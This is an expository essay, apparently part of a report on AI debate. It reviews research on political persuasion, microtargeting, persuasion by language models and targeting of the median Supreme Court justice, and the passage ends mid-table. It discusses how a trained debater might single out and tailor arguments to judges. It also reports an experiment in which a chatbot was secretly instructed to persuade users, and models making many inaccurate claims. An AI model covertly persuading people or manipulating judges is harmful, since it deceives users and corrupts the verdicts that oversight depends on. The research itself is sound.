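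Contact earlier in the campaign could persuade voters, but the effect didn't last. The table shows changes in support, in percentage points, from four campaigns that Kalla and Broockman examined. Only the figures in the first results column are statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Contact near the election |
|---|---|---|---|
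| Letters in state legislative races | +3.0 | −0.7 | +1.6 |
| Television advertisements in a race for governor | +5.4 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Doorstep visits in Ohio's 2016 Senate race | +5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Doorstep visits in a 2015 Washington legislative race | +5.8 | +1.9 | Not measured |

Kalla and Broockman attribute this to what voters already know. Close to a general election, people have heard the main arguments from both sides and know each candidate's party, so one more message gives them little new information. In referendums, where the ballot shows no party, contact moved the vote by an average of 3.2 points. The average for primaries was 4.5 points, but that estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero.

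A panel judging a car ban is probably more like voters in a referendum. The judges have no party label to follow, unless the parties have already taken sides on car bans, and they may not have heard the arguments before. But they hear both sides at once, which tends to weaken arguments that work only by drawing attention to one consideration.

The opposing campaign didn't know which voters had been chosen at random for contact, so it couldn't concentrate its replies on them. These results therefore avoid a problem that critics saw in older campaign research, where persuasion might look weak only because each side cancels out the other's efforts, as two debaters do when they push the same judge equally hard.

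### Campaigns that found the right voters

Kalla and Broockman found three cases in which contact seemed to work close to a general election. In each case, the campaign had invested heavily in finding persuadable voters and was opposing an unusual candidate.

In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and wrote only to those who supported abortion rights. Many didn't know that the Republican senator did not consistently support those rights. The letter corrected this and moved the vote by 3.9 points. These voters may not have looked undecided to a pollster, but they were good targets because they disagreed with a candidate on an important issue without realising it.

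In North Carolina in 2016, Working America's canvassers left flyers criticising the Republican governor over a law that restricted which public bathrooms transgender people could use. An experiment suggested that the flyers moved black voters towards the Democrat and white voters away from him. The organisation hadn't expected this, and learned only by testing which voters its generic argument was winning and which it was losing. It then removed many white voters from its list.

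The third case was the presidential race in Ohio, where Working America used the results of an earlier experiment to choose whom to visit. Its later visits appeared to raise support for Hillary Clinton by 2.8 points. But Kalla and Broockman could not assign these visits at random, so they compared changes in opinion between people who were and weren't contacted. They also looked at the Senate race in Ohio and both races in North Carolina. The average estimated effect across all four races was just under one point, and the true average could easily be zero.

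Kalla and Broockman warn in the paper that all three successes could be flukes. They are much more confident in a short guide for campaigns, *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters About Candidates*. They write there that targeting based on experiments added 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race, and they report 9.3 per 100 in another state's Senate race. The paper's caution seems more justified, given how uncertain the estimates are.

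If the successes are real, they are evidence against targeting judges by how undecided they seem. Kalla and Broockman found no consistent effect among independents in their own studies, whether or not they counted people who leaned towards a party as independents. The Oregon case suggests that a debater should look for a judge who leans towards the opponent's answer but holds a value that it violates. On the car-ban panel, that could be a shopkeeper who opposes the ban to protect local trade but has never heard that it would bring more people into the centre on foot.

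### What voters already know

In a later paper, *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, the same two researchers tested two possible explanations for these small effects (Broockman and Kalla, 2023). Voters might be so loyal to their party that they resist any information against it, or they might update their beliefs sensibly but learn little from most campaign messages. The researchers ran four survey experiments during the 2020 presidential race, showing 291 messages to a total of 113,742 people.

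The results supported the second explanation. Messages about a candidate moved people more when they knew less about that candidate, and messages with more information were more persuasive. Some messages led people to abandon their own party's candidate. So the right information can move partisans, at least in a survey taken soon after they receive it.

The earlier calculations treated an argument as equally strong for every judge, but a fact doesn't move a judge who already knows it. So a judge at 80% who has never thought about disabled drivers may move further than a judge at 50% who has heard every argument. If the information were equally new to both, the judge at 50% would still move more.

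### Advertisements and independent voters

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested directly whether political advertisements move some kinds of voters more than others. They ran 59 experiments of the same design with 49 advertisements during the 2016 presidential campaign. The 34,000 participants watched either campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement, then answered a short survey.

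On average, an advertisement changed a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It changed the intended vote by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The true effects seemed to vary little across experiments, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points for the vote.

Coppock and colleagues found no clear sign that independents were easier to persuade than partisans. Residents of contested states were no easier to persuade than people elsewhere, even though they saw far more advertising. In one of the clearest effects, advertisements favouring the Democratic side raised Democrats' intention to vote for its candidate by 2.7 points.

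The study was not precise enough to settle the question, although its result looks like strong evidence against targeting the middle. If partisans have a 90% or 10% chance of voting for a candidate and independents have a 50% chance, the formula p(1 − p) predicts that independents will move about 2.8 times as far. With an average effect of 0.7 points and independents making up between a quarter and a third of the sample, the gap between the groups should be slightly under one point.

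Coppock and colleagues estimated that independents moved 0.9 points more than Republicans, which is close to that prediction. But the standard error was two points, so the result is also consistent with no difference, or with independents moving several points more. Even with 34,000 people, the study could not detect a gap as small as the formula predicts. It does show that any gap is probably only a few points, at least for a single advertisement in a presidential race.

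Jacobs-Harukawa, in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, found a larger difference when an algorithm chose each person's advertisement. This targeting had a sizeable effect on voters without a party and almost none on partisans. But the experiment included only 586 voters without a party, and it tested the effect of matching advertisements to people, which is a separate question from who is easiest to persuade.

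### Two million voters with middling scores

Coppock and colleagues' participants saw only one or two advertisements each. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested a whole campaign. Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, spent $8.9 million over eight months of 2020 on online advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five contested states. It aimed them at people it considered persuadable, with Trump support scores between 30 and 70, who were neither very likely nor very unlikely to vote. It withheld the advertisements from a random comparison group. Among the rest, people the platforms could identify saw an average of 754 advertisements each.

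The campaign had no detectable effect on overall turnout. It raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points among people with scores between 30 and 40, who leaned towards Biden, and lowered it by 0.3 points among those between 60 and 70, who leaned towards Trump. It changed turnout by no more than 0.2 points among people with scores between 40 and 60.

Aggarwal and colleagues could see from public records who had voted, but not for whom, so their results don't show that the people in the middle were the hardest to persuade. If thousands of people with scores near 50 had switched from Trump to Biden, their turnout would not have changed and the study would not have detected the switch. The lower turnout among Trump leaners could mean that the advertisements changed their opinion of him, or only that they became less enthusiastic.

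The difference between Biden leaners and Trump leaners is also fairly weak evidence. It was only just statistically significant, and the researchers chose to compare people by support score after seeing data on early voting. They had planned to use party registration, but it was missing for 72% of the sample.

### What campaign experiments can measure

Secret ballots limit all of this research. Researchers can either measure real votes for a whole area or ask individuals how they voted and trust their answers. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) took the first approach, comparing election results between precincts where a campaign did and did not show digital advertisements. They found only a small effect on vote share. This approach avoids the problems of surveys, but researchers cannot see which voters moved. Experiments with AI debate don't have this limitation, because researchers can record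 every judge's vote.

Most campaign experiments also test a small intervention, such as one letter or visit, which competes with months of news, conversations and other advertising. Many small effects could add up to a larger one that these experiments miss. A judge in an AI debate reads the whole argument immediately before voting. In Rahman and colleagues' study of COVID-19 claims, human judges changed about a quarter of their verdicts during debates, in one direction or the other. Campaign contact moved the vote by less than five percentage points on average, even in primaries and referendums. The near-zero averages from general elections are therefore a poor guide to how much a debater can move a judge.

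Survey experiments have the opposite weakness. People watch an advertisement because a researcher asks them to, and report their opinion before they have time to forget it. Nickerson and Rogers (2020) argue in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think* that such studies probably overstate what campaigns achieve, partly because voters' party loyalties are not fully active in an experiment. This objection is weaker for judges, whose situation is much like that of people in a survey experiment.

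Differences between groups are harder to measure than averages. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* criticises research on digital platforms for reporting averages that may hide effects on the people a campaign targeted. But if a researcher splits a sample into two equal groups, the difference between their average responses has twice the standard error of the overall average, so measuring it with the same precision takes four times as many people. Campaigns that test many small groups will also find some that seem persuadable just by chance, so they need to test those groups again before relying on the result.

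## Does a message tailored to its reader persuade more?

Once a debater has chosen a judge to persuade, it can use a generic argument or tailor one to that judge. Experiments with voters and the general public suggest that tailoring usually adds little to a good generic argument. However, one large study found a substantial gain from tailoring based on records of how people had responded to earlier messages. A debater gets the same kind of information in training.

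### What to compare a tailored message with

Whether tailoring "works" depends on the comparison. Suppose half of a city's voters live in the centre and half commute to it, and the campaign for a car ban has three arguments. These invented figures show how many percentage points each argument adds to support for the ban:

| Argument | Residents | Commuters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air | 6 | 2 | 4 |
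| Cheaper buses | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Safer streets | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A tailored campaign that tells residents about cleaner air and commuters about cheaper buses raises support by an average of 5.5 points compared with no message. Telling everyone about cleaner air raises it by 4 points, so tailoring adds only 1.5. The 5.5-point gain also includes the effect of having any argument at all. The tailored campaign does 2.5 points better than giving each person one of the three arguments at random, but part of that gain comes from dropping the weak arguments.

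Some experiments compare tailored messages with messages meant for someone else, which are even easier to beat. If the campaign told residents about buses and commuters about air, it would gain only 1.5 points, so tailoring would seem to add 4.

Tailoring helps only when different people respond best to different arguments. If the argument about cheaper buses moved commuters by just 1 point, cleaner air would be the best argument for both groups, and tailoring would add nothing. The campaign would still have a reason to target residents, because they would respond to the cleaner air argument three times as strongly as commuters.

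Several of the best-known successes come from the easier comparisons. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, matched political advertisements to people's personalities and found a small advantage in all four of their studies. They estimated that removing a typical mismatch would persuade another 2,490 of every 100,000 people. That shows how much a mismatch reduces persuasion, but a good generic advertisement might have avoided the same loss.

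Their estimate also came from ratings of how persuasive an advertisement seemed, which may not show whether it changed anyone's mind. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's style changed people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on whether they donated.

Jacobs-Harukawa compared advertisements chosen by an algorithm with advertisements assigned at random, so the benefit he found for voters without a party may have come partly from showing them fewer weak ones.

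In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that personality-matched advertisements kept an advantage over other advertisements even when a pop-up told people about the matching. By the rough test for judge hacking given earlier, an argument that still works after such a disclosure counts as persuasion. But people may have ignored the pop-ups, and an opposing debater could explain much more specifically why its rival chose an argument.

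### Choosing among tested advertisements

*Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) used the hardest comparison. The researchers began by showing video advertisements to more than 23,000 people, according to MIT News (*Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*). The advertisements were about either the US Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill, or universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Each person saw one advertisement or only basic information about the policy, so the researchers could measure how much each advertisement persuaded different kinds of people.

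They then trained a machine-learning model on these responses and used it to choose advertisements for a new group. More than 5,000 people saw either the advertisement chosen for them, the one that had done best overall, one picked at random, or no advertisement. The model used one to four characteristics of each person, such as party, age, ideology and moral values. Tappin and colleagues call this targeting, but it is tailoring in the sense used here.

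Advertisements matched on one characteristic were about 70% more effective than the best single advertisement. Matching on more characteristics did not make them more effective. A debater might therefore gain most of the advantage of tailoring by knowing one broad fact about a judge, such as their political leaning, which it could often guess from a few past votes.

The advantage of tailoring differed considerably between the two policies. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, note that even random advertisements changed opinion on basic income, whereas only the tailored ones clearly did on immigration. Tailoring seems to have mattered most where generic messages were less effective. Its benefits were smaller still in a second experiment, which simulated a less common kind of campaign.

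David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the results were "clearly not mind control". He said political campaigns might find them hard to reproduce because they rarely learn whose mind they changed, while a company that advertises products on Facebook learns who bought them and can keep improving its choices. A trained debater is more like the company, because it receives a verdict after every debate.

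Testing can also produce a better generic message, and the gain can be large. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran on 617 of their own advertisements, with more than 500,000 respondents. The data came from the testing company's complete archive, so campaigns could not hide disappointing results.

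| Elections | Average effect on vote choice (points) | Standard deviation between advertisements (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

A campaign could use this variation by making several advertisements and broadcasting only the best. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the best of five is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With perfect testing, broadcasting the best of five would raise the effect from 2.3 to about 4.0 points in the 2018 races (roughly 75%) and from 0.8 to about 1.15 in the presidential race (roughly 45%), without any tailoring. Real tests are imperfect, so actual gains would be smaller.

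Guessing which message will persuade is a poor substitute for testing it. Hewitt and colleagues checked whether many features of an advertisement, such as its tone, messenger and emotional appeal, predicted how persuasive it was. None predicted much of the variation, and features that helped in 2018 often failed to help in 2020. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, suggests that people struggle to set aside their own reaction to an advertisement when they guess how it will affect someone different from them.

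Training on verdicts also tests arguments over thousands of debates, so it would improve a debater's generic arguments whether or not the debater learned to tailor its message to the judges.

### Messages that language models write for one person

Tappin and colleagues' model could only choose from existing advertisements, whereas a language model can write a new message for each reader. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested such messages in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. They had GPT-4 write arguments of about 200 words on four political issues for 8,587 people. For some readers, GPT-4 received one to nine facts about the person, such as age, religion or party, and was told to use them without mentioning them. For others, it received no facts or false ones.

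The tailored messages raised support by an average of 4.8 percentage points and the generic ones by 6.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Messages based on nine facts about the reader did no better than those based on one. On sanctions against China, tailored messages clearly did worse, raising support by 7.3 points compared with 11.9 for the generic message.

Generic messages raised support for NATO by 8.4 points, compared with 5.6 for tailored messages and 1.0 for messages written for the wrong kind of person. An experiment with only the last two groups would have made tailoring look very effective.

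Hackenburg and Margetts offer several explanations. The best argument for a policy may be the same for most people. GPT-4 may also misjudge what members of a group believe, or treat them as all thinking alike, and so write something stereotyped and off-putting. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with critics that their result did not show that AI could never benefit from tailoring, since they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it.

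*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that tailored messages were not clearly better than generic ones. It reports two experiments, one on immigration and one on teachers' political views in schools, each with about 1,800 people. GPT-4 always argued against the person's existing position. All but one of its approaches changed opinions in both experiments, usually by 2.5 to 4 percentage points.

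The experiments could reliably detect a difference of about two points. If tailoring had increased the effect by 70%, the difference would have been roughly 1.8 to 2.8 points, so the experiments would probably have detected it. They could have missed a gain of half a point.

The researchers also reduced each of GPT-4's messages to one sentence. In this form, the tailored and generic messages made largely the same arguments, although the full texts were noticeably different, so GPT-4 had mostly changed the presentation. A debater that talks about disabled drivers because a judge cares for a disabled parent is changing the argument itself, and these experiments barely tested that kind of tailoring.

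*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on tailoring messages with personal data. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK talked with one of 19 language models about political issues. The researchers tried giving the model a person's initial opinion and written reasons for it. They also trained models on conversations that included this information and nine demographic and political facts, and built a scoring model that used all of it to choose the most persuasive reply.

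Across these methods, personal data added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect, and no method added more than one point in any study. A typical conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, so the gain was about 5%. The estimate is precise enough to show that the gain was real but small.

Other changes increased persuasion more than tailoring did. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive. For open-source models, using a scoring model to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies added a similar amount. That scoring model resembles the predictor of verdicts that Irving and colleagues proposed for debate, so practising against a simulated judge could help a debater even without information about individual judges. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the audience's own values, did worse than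 the plain instruction to persuade.

### Personal data in a live debate

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested tailoring in a format closer to AI debate. In the study, 900 people each argued a randomly assigned side of a social or political question for ten minutes, against either GPT-4 or another person. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. In half the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

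Salvi and colleagues measured whether people moved towards their opponent's side after a debate. The odds of greater agreement were 81% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with personal data about them than when it was a human without such data. For GPT-4 without personal data, the odds were 22% higher than for the same human opponents, but this difference was not statistically significant. Personal data did not make human opponents more persuasive.

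The article originally also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal data than without it. In September 2026, Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* retracted that claim because of a calculation error. Personal data raised the odds of agreeing by an estimated 49%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. For someone with a 50% chance of agreeing, that would mean a new chance of about 60% (plausible range 49% to 69%). The result is consistent with a large benefit from tailoring, but also with one as small as in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*.

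Participants also debated and judged their own opinions. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, they tended to move further towards the side they had been told to defend, which often happens when people argue for a position. A judge who only reads a debate hasn't argued for a side, so they would resist a tailored message less.

### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Format | What the persuader knew | Comparison | Effect of tailoring |
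|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues | Existing video advertisements | One to four traits, and earlier viewers' responses | Best advertisement in testing | About 70% more effective |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One written message | One to nine traits | Generic GPT-4 message | 4.8 points, compared with 6.2 |
| Argyle and colleagues | One written message | Demographics and political views | Generic GPT-4 message | No clear difference |
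| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | Conversation | Initial opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine traits | Same kind of model without personal data | 0.43 points more |
| Salvi and colleagues | Live debate | Six traits | GPT-4 without personal data | Odds 49% higher, but uncertain |

Tappin and colleagues found a benefit from tailoring, but the studies of written GPT-4 messages did not. The choice of comparison message cannot explain this difference. Tappin and colleagues compared tailored advertisements with one that had already won a test, while the GPT-4 studies compared tailored messages with a generic first attempt. If the comparison were the main reason, the GPT-4 studies should have been the ones to find a benefit, because their comparison message was easier to beat.

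A better explanation is that the persuaders had different information. Tappin and colleagues' model used data on which advertisements had persuaded which people. GPT-4 had only a few traits from which to predict what might appeal to a reader, and its messages often made the same argument in different words. Some of the scoring models in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* were also trained on people's responses and still gained little from personal data. But they chose among replies to a single prompt, and those replies probably differed much less than separately made advertisements.

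Conversation may also make personal data less useful. Someone who objects that a policy costs too much has told the chatbot what to address, even if it had no profile of them. The generic versions in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* could therefore adapt during the conversation. Judges who silently read a debate reveal nothing, so advance information about them could be more useful. Letting judges question the debaters would make it less so, though the questions would also give both debaters something new to tailor their arguments to.

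The results also look further apart than they are because researchers report them on different scales. If an advertisement moves opinion by one point, a 70% improvement adds 0.7 points, which is not far from 0.43.

For a debater, the most important difference is between guessing and learning from responses. A model that reads a judge's profile for the first time has to guess, as GPT-4 did, and will probably gain little from tailoring. A model trained for thousands of debates before the same panel has the kind of information that Tappin and colleagues found can make tailoring worthwhile, at least on some issues.

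### Supplying more arguments instead of tailored ones

The strongest recent results on AI persuasion did not depend on tailoring. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human persuaders on ten UK policy questions. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the questions, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. They moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more.

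All the AI systems in these conversations used the same information-heavy strategy. No condition compared tailored with generic arguments, so the result shows how strong a generic approach can be but not what tailoring would add. Some indirect evidence about tailoring comes from the human persuaders, who reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts in most of their conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts.

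The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they supplied. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to messages of human length at human speed, they made about 12 and were exactly as persuasive as the coached elite debaters.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why more claims might help, including that each one raises the chance of reaching the argument a particular person is most receptive to. If so, making more claims partly substitutes for tailoring. A debater with unlimited space could cover exemptions, trade, air quality and freedom, and let each judge find the point that matters to them.

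Debates usually have word limits. The restricted AI systems wrote about 350 words per conversation, compared with about 1,900 for the unrestricted ones. In Carro and colleagues' panel experiments, each debater was limited to 300 words. A debater with so little space has to leave out some judges' concerns, and identifying the judge who matters could help it choose which to address. Short messages aren't enough to make tailoring work, since it didn't make the 200-word messages in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment more persuasive, but GPT-4 was given only readers' general traits in that experiment, not their actual concerns.

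A longer limit would weaken this reason for tailoring, but it could also let in more false claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, instructions to supply information made some models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o went from 78% accurate claims to 62%. In the 2026 experiments, people who had heard more false claims were barely more likely to think that their partner had lied or made things up. An opposing debater could expose some false claims, but would struggle to answer dozens at once.

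Few of the newer experiments isolate tailoring. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that had explicitly used personalised messages. Two experiments from 2026 add to the evidence, although neither concerned political opinions:

- *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared personalised, generic and falsely personalised appeals for donations. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in the second of two studies but not in the first. Falsely personalised appeals did worst in both, which supports the earlier suspicion that a wrong profile of a judge is worse than none.
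- Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people ask language models for advice every day for five days. Models that remembered earlier conversations or had survey answers about the person changed how people sought advice and shared information. The researchers did not test whether those models were better at changing opinions.

### Lasting opinions and real votes

Nearly all of these results come from survey experiments, which measure immediate effects well. They cannot show how often people would encounter such a message in ordinary life, or whether it would change a vote weeks later.

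Velez and colleagues measured how much the setting affects persuasion. They built a general-purpose chatbot, and 3,160 people used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version and, at the end, had one conversation about basic income that was openly meant to persuade them.

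The open conversation raised support for the side it argued by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert persuasion raised it by 1 point, which could be due to chance, although a more sensitive three-question scale detected a small effect. About 40% of people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. When the chatbot did raise it, the mention had a median length of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People with more opportunities for such conversations were not more persuaded.

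This experiment did not test tailoring either. In every group, the chatbot could use personal preferences that participants had brought from other AI systems, so there was no comparison group without that information.

The open conversation is the better guide to AI debate, since a debater does not have to wait for an opening or hide its purpose. But the person in that conversation heard no opponent, so a debater probably could not achieve the full 21 points against a capable rival.

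Even large persuasive effects fade over time. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 comparison with human experts, the AI systems' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. These follow-ups measured persuasion in general, so it is unknown whether the effect of a tailored message fades faster or more slowly.

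There is even less evidence about behaviour. Argyle and colleagues asked people whether they would vote for a candidate with a given position, and Velez and colleagues treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a hypothetical ballot. Neither observed a real vote. Hewitt and colleagues expect advertisements to have much smaller effects in actual campaigns than in their tests. The 2026 experiments did let people make a real decision, to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI systems raised donations by 21 pence per person and professional canvassers by 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

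The panel votes before the effect of a message wears off, so fading does not make a debater less likely to win. Fading matters more for how the developer uses the verdict. If training treats a panel's answer to a value question as a record of what people want, that answer may reflect an opinion that some judges held for only a few weeks. A developer could check this by asking the same judges again a month later, without another debate.

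## How advocates address the median justice on a court

An appeals court resembles a panel judging an AI debate more closely than an electorate does. It has only a few members, their past votes are public, and opposing lawyers make long arguments and answer each other. On the US Supreme Court, nine justices decide by majority, so a lawyer usually needs five votes.

Clark, Montagnes and Spenkuch (2022), in *Politics from the Bench?*, describe how the justices reach a decision. Each side files written briefs, then usually gets 30 minutes to argue its case and answer the justices' questions. The justices then meet privately, take a preliminary vote and circulate draft opinions. In nearly one case in five, at least one justice changes their vote before the decision becomes final. The median justice therefore hears from colleagues after the lawyers have finished, whereas judges in most AI debates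 never confer.

A single justice's vote decides cases less often than the Court's reputation suggests. Of the 8,771 cases since the Second World War that Clark and colleagues studied, 38% were unanimous and about 18% had the narrowest possible majority. A justice's vote was pivotal 10.6% of the time. If nine justices voted independently at even odds, the figure would be 27%. Grimmett's model, in which the justices share a probability of voting yes that can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, gives 1/9, or about 11%, very close to the observed rate. The match may be partly luck, since the model treats all nine justices as alike.

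### How researchers find the median justice

A simple count of each justice's liberal and conservative votes can mislead, because the mix of cases changes from year to year. Martin, Quinn and Epstein (2005), in *The Median Justice on the U.S. Supreme Court*, instead use a model that estimates the positions of the justices and the character of the cases together. In outline:

probability that justice j votes to reverse the lower court in case k = F(a_k + b_k × θ_j)

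Here θ_j is the justice's position on a line from left to right, and a_k is the case's general pull towards reversal. The term b_k measures how sharply the case divides left from right, and in which direction. F turns the total into a probability. The model estimates the positions and case terms from who votes with whom, without using anything the justices wrote. It lets each justice's position drift gradually over time.

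The votes don't determine these positions exactly, so researchers estimate each justice's probability of being the median. A computer draws thousands of sets of positions that fit the votes. If a justice comes fifth of nine in 70% of them, that justice has a 70% chance of being the median. Martin and colleagues identify the most likely median for every term since 1937, and Martin and Quinn later extended the scores to the term that began in October 2024.

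The order of the justices is more reliable than the distances between them. Lauderdale and Clark (2012), in *The Supreme Court's Many Median Justices*, point out that nine people can split in only so many ways, so their votes give little information about how far apart they are. Comparisons across decades are even less reliable. The scores rank the term that began in October 1972 as the most conservative between 1937 and 2009, yet in that term the Court recognised a right to abortion by seven votes to two.

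A debater facing the same three judges repeatedly could find the median from their votes, without any such model. If the judges fall along one line, the other two never outvote the middle one, so the best guess is the judge who dissents least often. But the debater would learn much less from the votes about how hard that judge is to persuade.

### A different median for different cases

Lauderdale and Clark also doubt that one ranking fits every case. Between October 1967 and May 1969, the justices divided in 175 cases. Hugo Black was the most conservative of the nine in the 91 cases about criminal procedure and civil rights, but the third most liberal in the other 84. Their rankings make Earl Warren the median justice in the first group and William Brennan the median in the second.

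They then estimated a separate ranking for each of 4,186 divided decisions between 1953 and 2006, giving more weight to votes in cases that were close in subject, in time or in the citation network. A single ranking misclassified 3,148 of about 36,000 votes, and the separate rankings misclassified 2,534, so accuracy rose only from 91% to 93%.

That small improvement still changes which justice is the median. Sandra Day O'Connor was the median throughout the 1990s and early 2000s under one ranking for all cases, and Anthony Kennedy never was, but they shared the position under the adjustable ranking. O'Connor was especially likely to hold it in cases about privacy, criminal procedure and civil rights, while Kennedy held it most often in economic and tax cases. Every justice in the data was the estimated median at least once.

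Above the Law's *The Myth of the Modern Swing Vote* (2025) found a similar pattern in 104 decisions from the terms since 2020, all decided 5–4 or 6–3. Coalitions varied by issue, and there was no single swing vote. But many of those cases had no pivotal vote, because one justice could not have reversed a 6–3 decision by switching sides.

All this supports the earlier expectation that a debater could learn the order of a panel within one family of questions but should not rely on it across families. It also gives lawyers a reason to argue over what a case is about. *Attorneys, Merits Briefs, and U.S. Supreme Court Decision Making* (Schoenherr, 2020) describes how attorneys use briefs to steer the justices towards favourable areas of law. If O'Connor was the median on civil rights and Kennedy on taxation, a lawyer who persuaded the Court to treat a dispute as a tax case might also have changed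 which justice was the median. A debater that moves the car-ban debate from air quality to trade might likewise change which judge is the median.

### Who casts the deciding vote

Even the justice who is the median on an issue does not always cast the deciding vote. The Monkey Cage's *The Swing Justice* (2013) summarises a study by the political scientists Peter Enns and Patrick Wohlfarth, who found that someone other than the median cast the pivotal vote in a substantial number of the Court's closest cases. They use "swing justice" to mean the most moderate member of a bare majority, which is closer to "pivotal judge" than to "swing judge" as defined earlier.

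Lauderdale and Clark note that in the term that began in October 2009, Justice Kennedy was on the losing side in nearly a third of the 18 cases that split 5–4. When the Court upheld President Obama's health-care law in 2012, Kennedy dissented and Chief Justice John Roberts cast the fifth vote.

Lee Epstein, reviewing the study for Jotwell, explains that a median justice's power depends on how close the neighbouring justices' views are to the median's. When several justices hold similar views near the middle, either wing can build a majority without the median. That is much harder when the median's views are far from the others', as Kennedy's were by 2013. It was also much harder to build a majority without the undecided judge on the balanced panel of three.

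Segelken (2013), in *What moves the Supreme Court's 'swing' justices?*, reports that Enns and Wohlfarth reviewed hundreds of decisions from 1953 to 2009 to learn what influences the justice who casts the deciding vote. Compared with other justices' votes, the swing justice's votes followed personal ideology less and public opinion more. They were also more likely to reflect the position of the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court.

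Part of this result may come from how the study selects its votes. A conservative justice who gives the liberals a fifth vote has already departed from the usual conservative position, so a set of such votes will look less ideological whatever the reason for them. The role of public opinion is also in dispute. Enns and Wohlfarth acknowledge in *Making Sense of the Supreme Court-Public Opinion Relationship* that the same events may change the minds of the justices and the public, and that nobody has a measure of the justices' sincere views that is independent of their votes.

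Clark and colleagues find that ideology predicts a justice's vote better when the vote is pivotal. This seems to contradict Enns and Wohlfarth, but Clark and colleagues count all five members of a 5–4 majority as pivotal, while Enns and Wohlfarth look only at the most moderate of the five.

In ordinary votes, the most conservative justices vote for the conservative side about 30 percentage points more often than the most liberal ones. In Clark and colleagues' strictest comparison, being pivotal widened that gap by 6.4 points, with a standard error of 3.1. The effect appeared mainly when the vote would also determine whether the decision set a clear precedent. Clark and colleagues suggest that justices usually apply the law as they read it, but give more weight to their own views when their vote will shape future law.

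If that is right, a justice may be harder to persuade when the vote matters most. The formula for choosing a target assumes that how easily a judge is persuaded doesn't depend on how much the vote matters. Judges who vote separately on an AI debate have less reason to behave this way, because they don't know whether their vote will decide the outcome. Judges who deliberate and know that the verdict will train a model might behave this way.

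### What lawyers write and say

People have long believed that lawyers try to win over the median justice. McGaver (2017), in *Getting Back to Basics*, quotes a 1947 magazine article by Arthur Schlesinger, who wrote that Justice Stanley Reed's position as "swing man" earned him "special solicitude" from his colleagues and lawyers. A 1949 law review article questioned whether Reed held that position in general or only on certain issues. The justices themselves encourage some adaptation, and Empirical SCOTUS's *Mirroring the Justices' Styles* (2024) includes the advice that "you need to know your audience". Lauderdale and Clark write that litigants need to tailor their arguments to the pivotal justice, but did not study whether litigants do so.

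Counting citations is one way to check. Feldman, in *The biggest names on the briefs*, recorded every case that the parties cited in 191 briefs from the 2024 term, and who had written each opinion. These are the totals for the eight justices whose counts Feldman reports:

| Author of the cited opinion | Pages of citations | On the Court in the 2024 term? |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts | 437 | Yes |
| Scalia | 387 | No |
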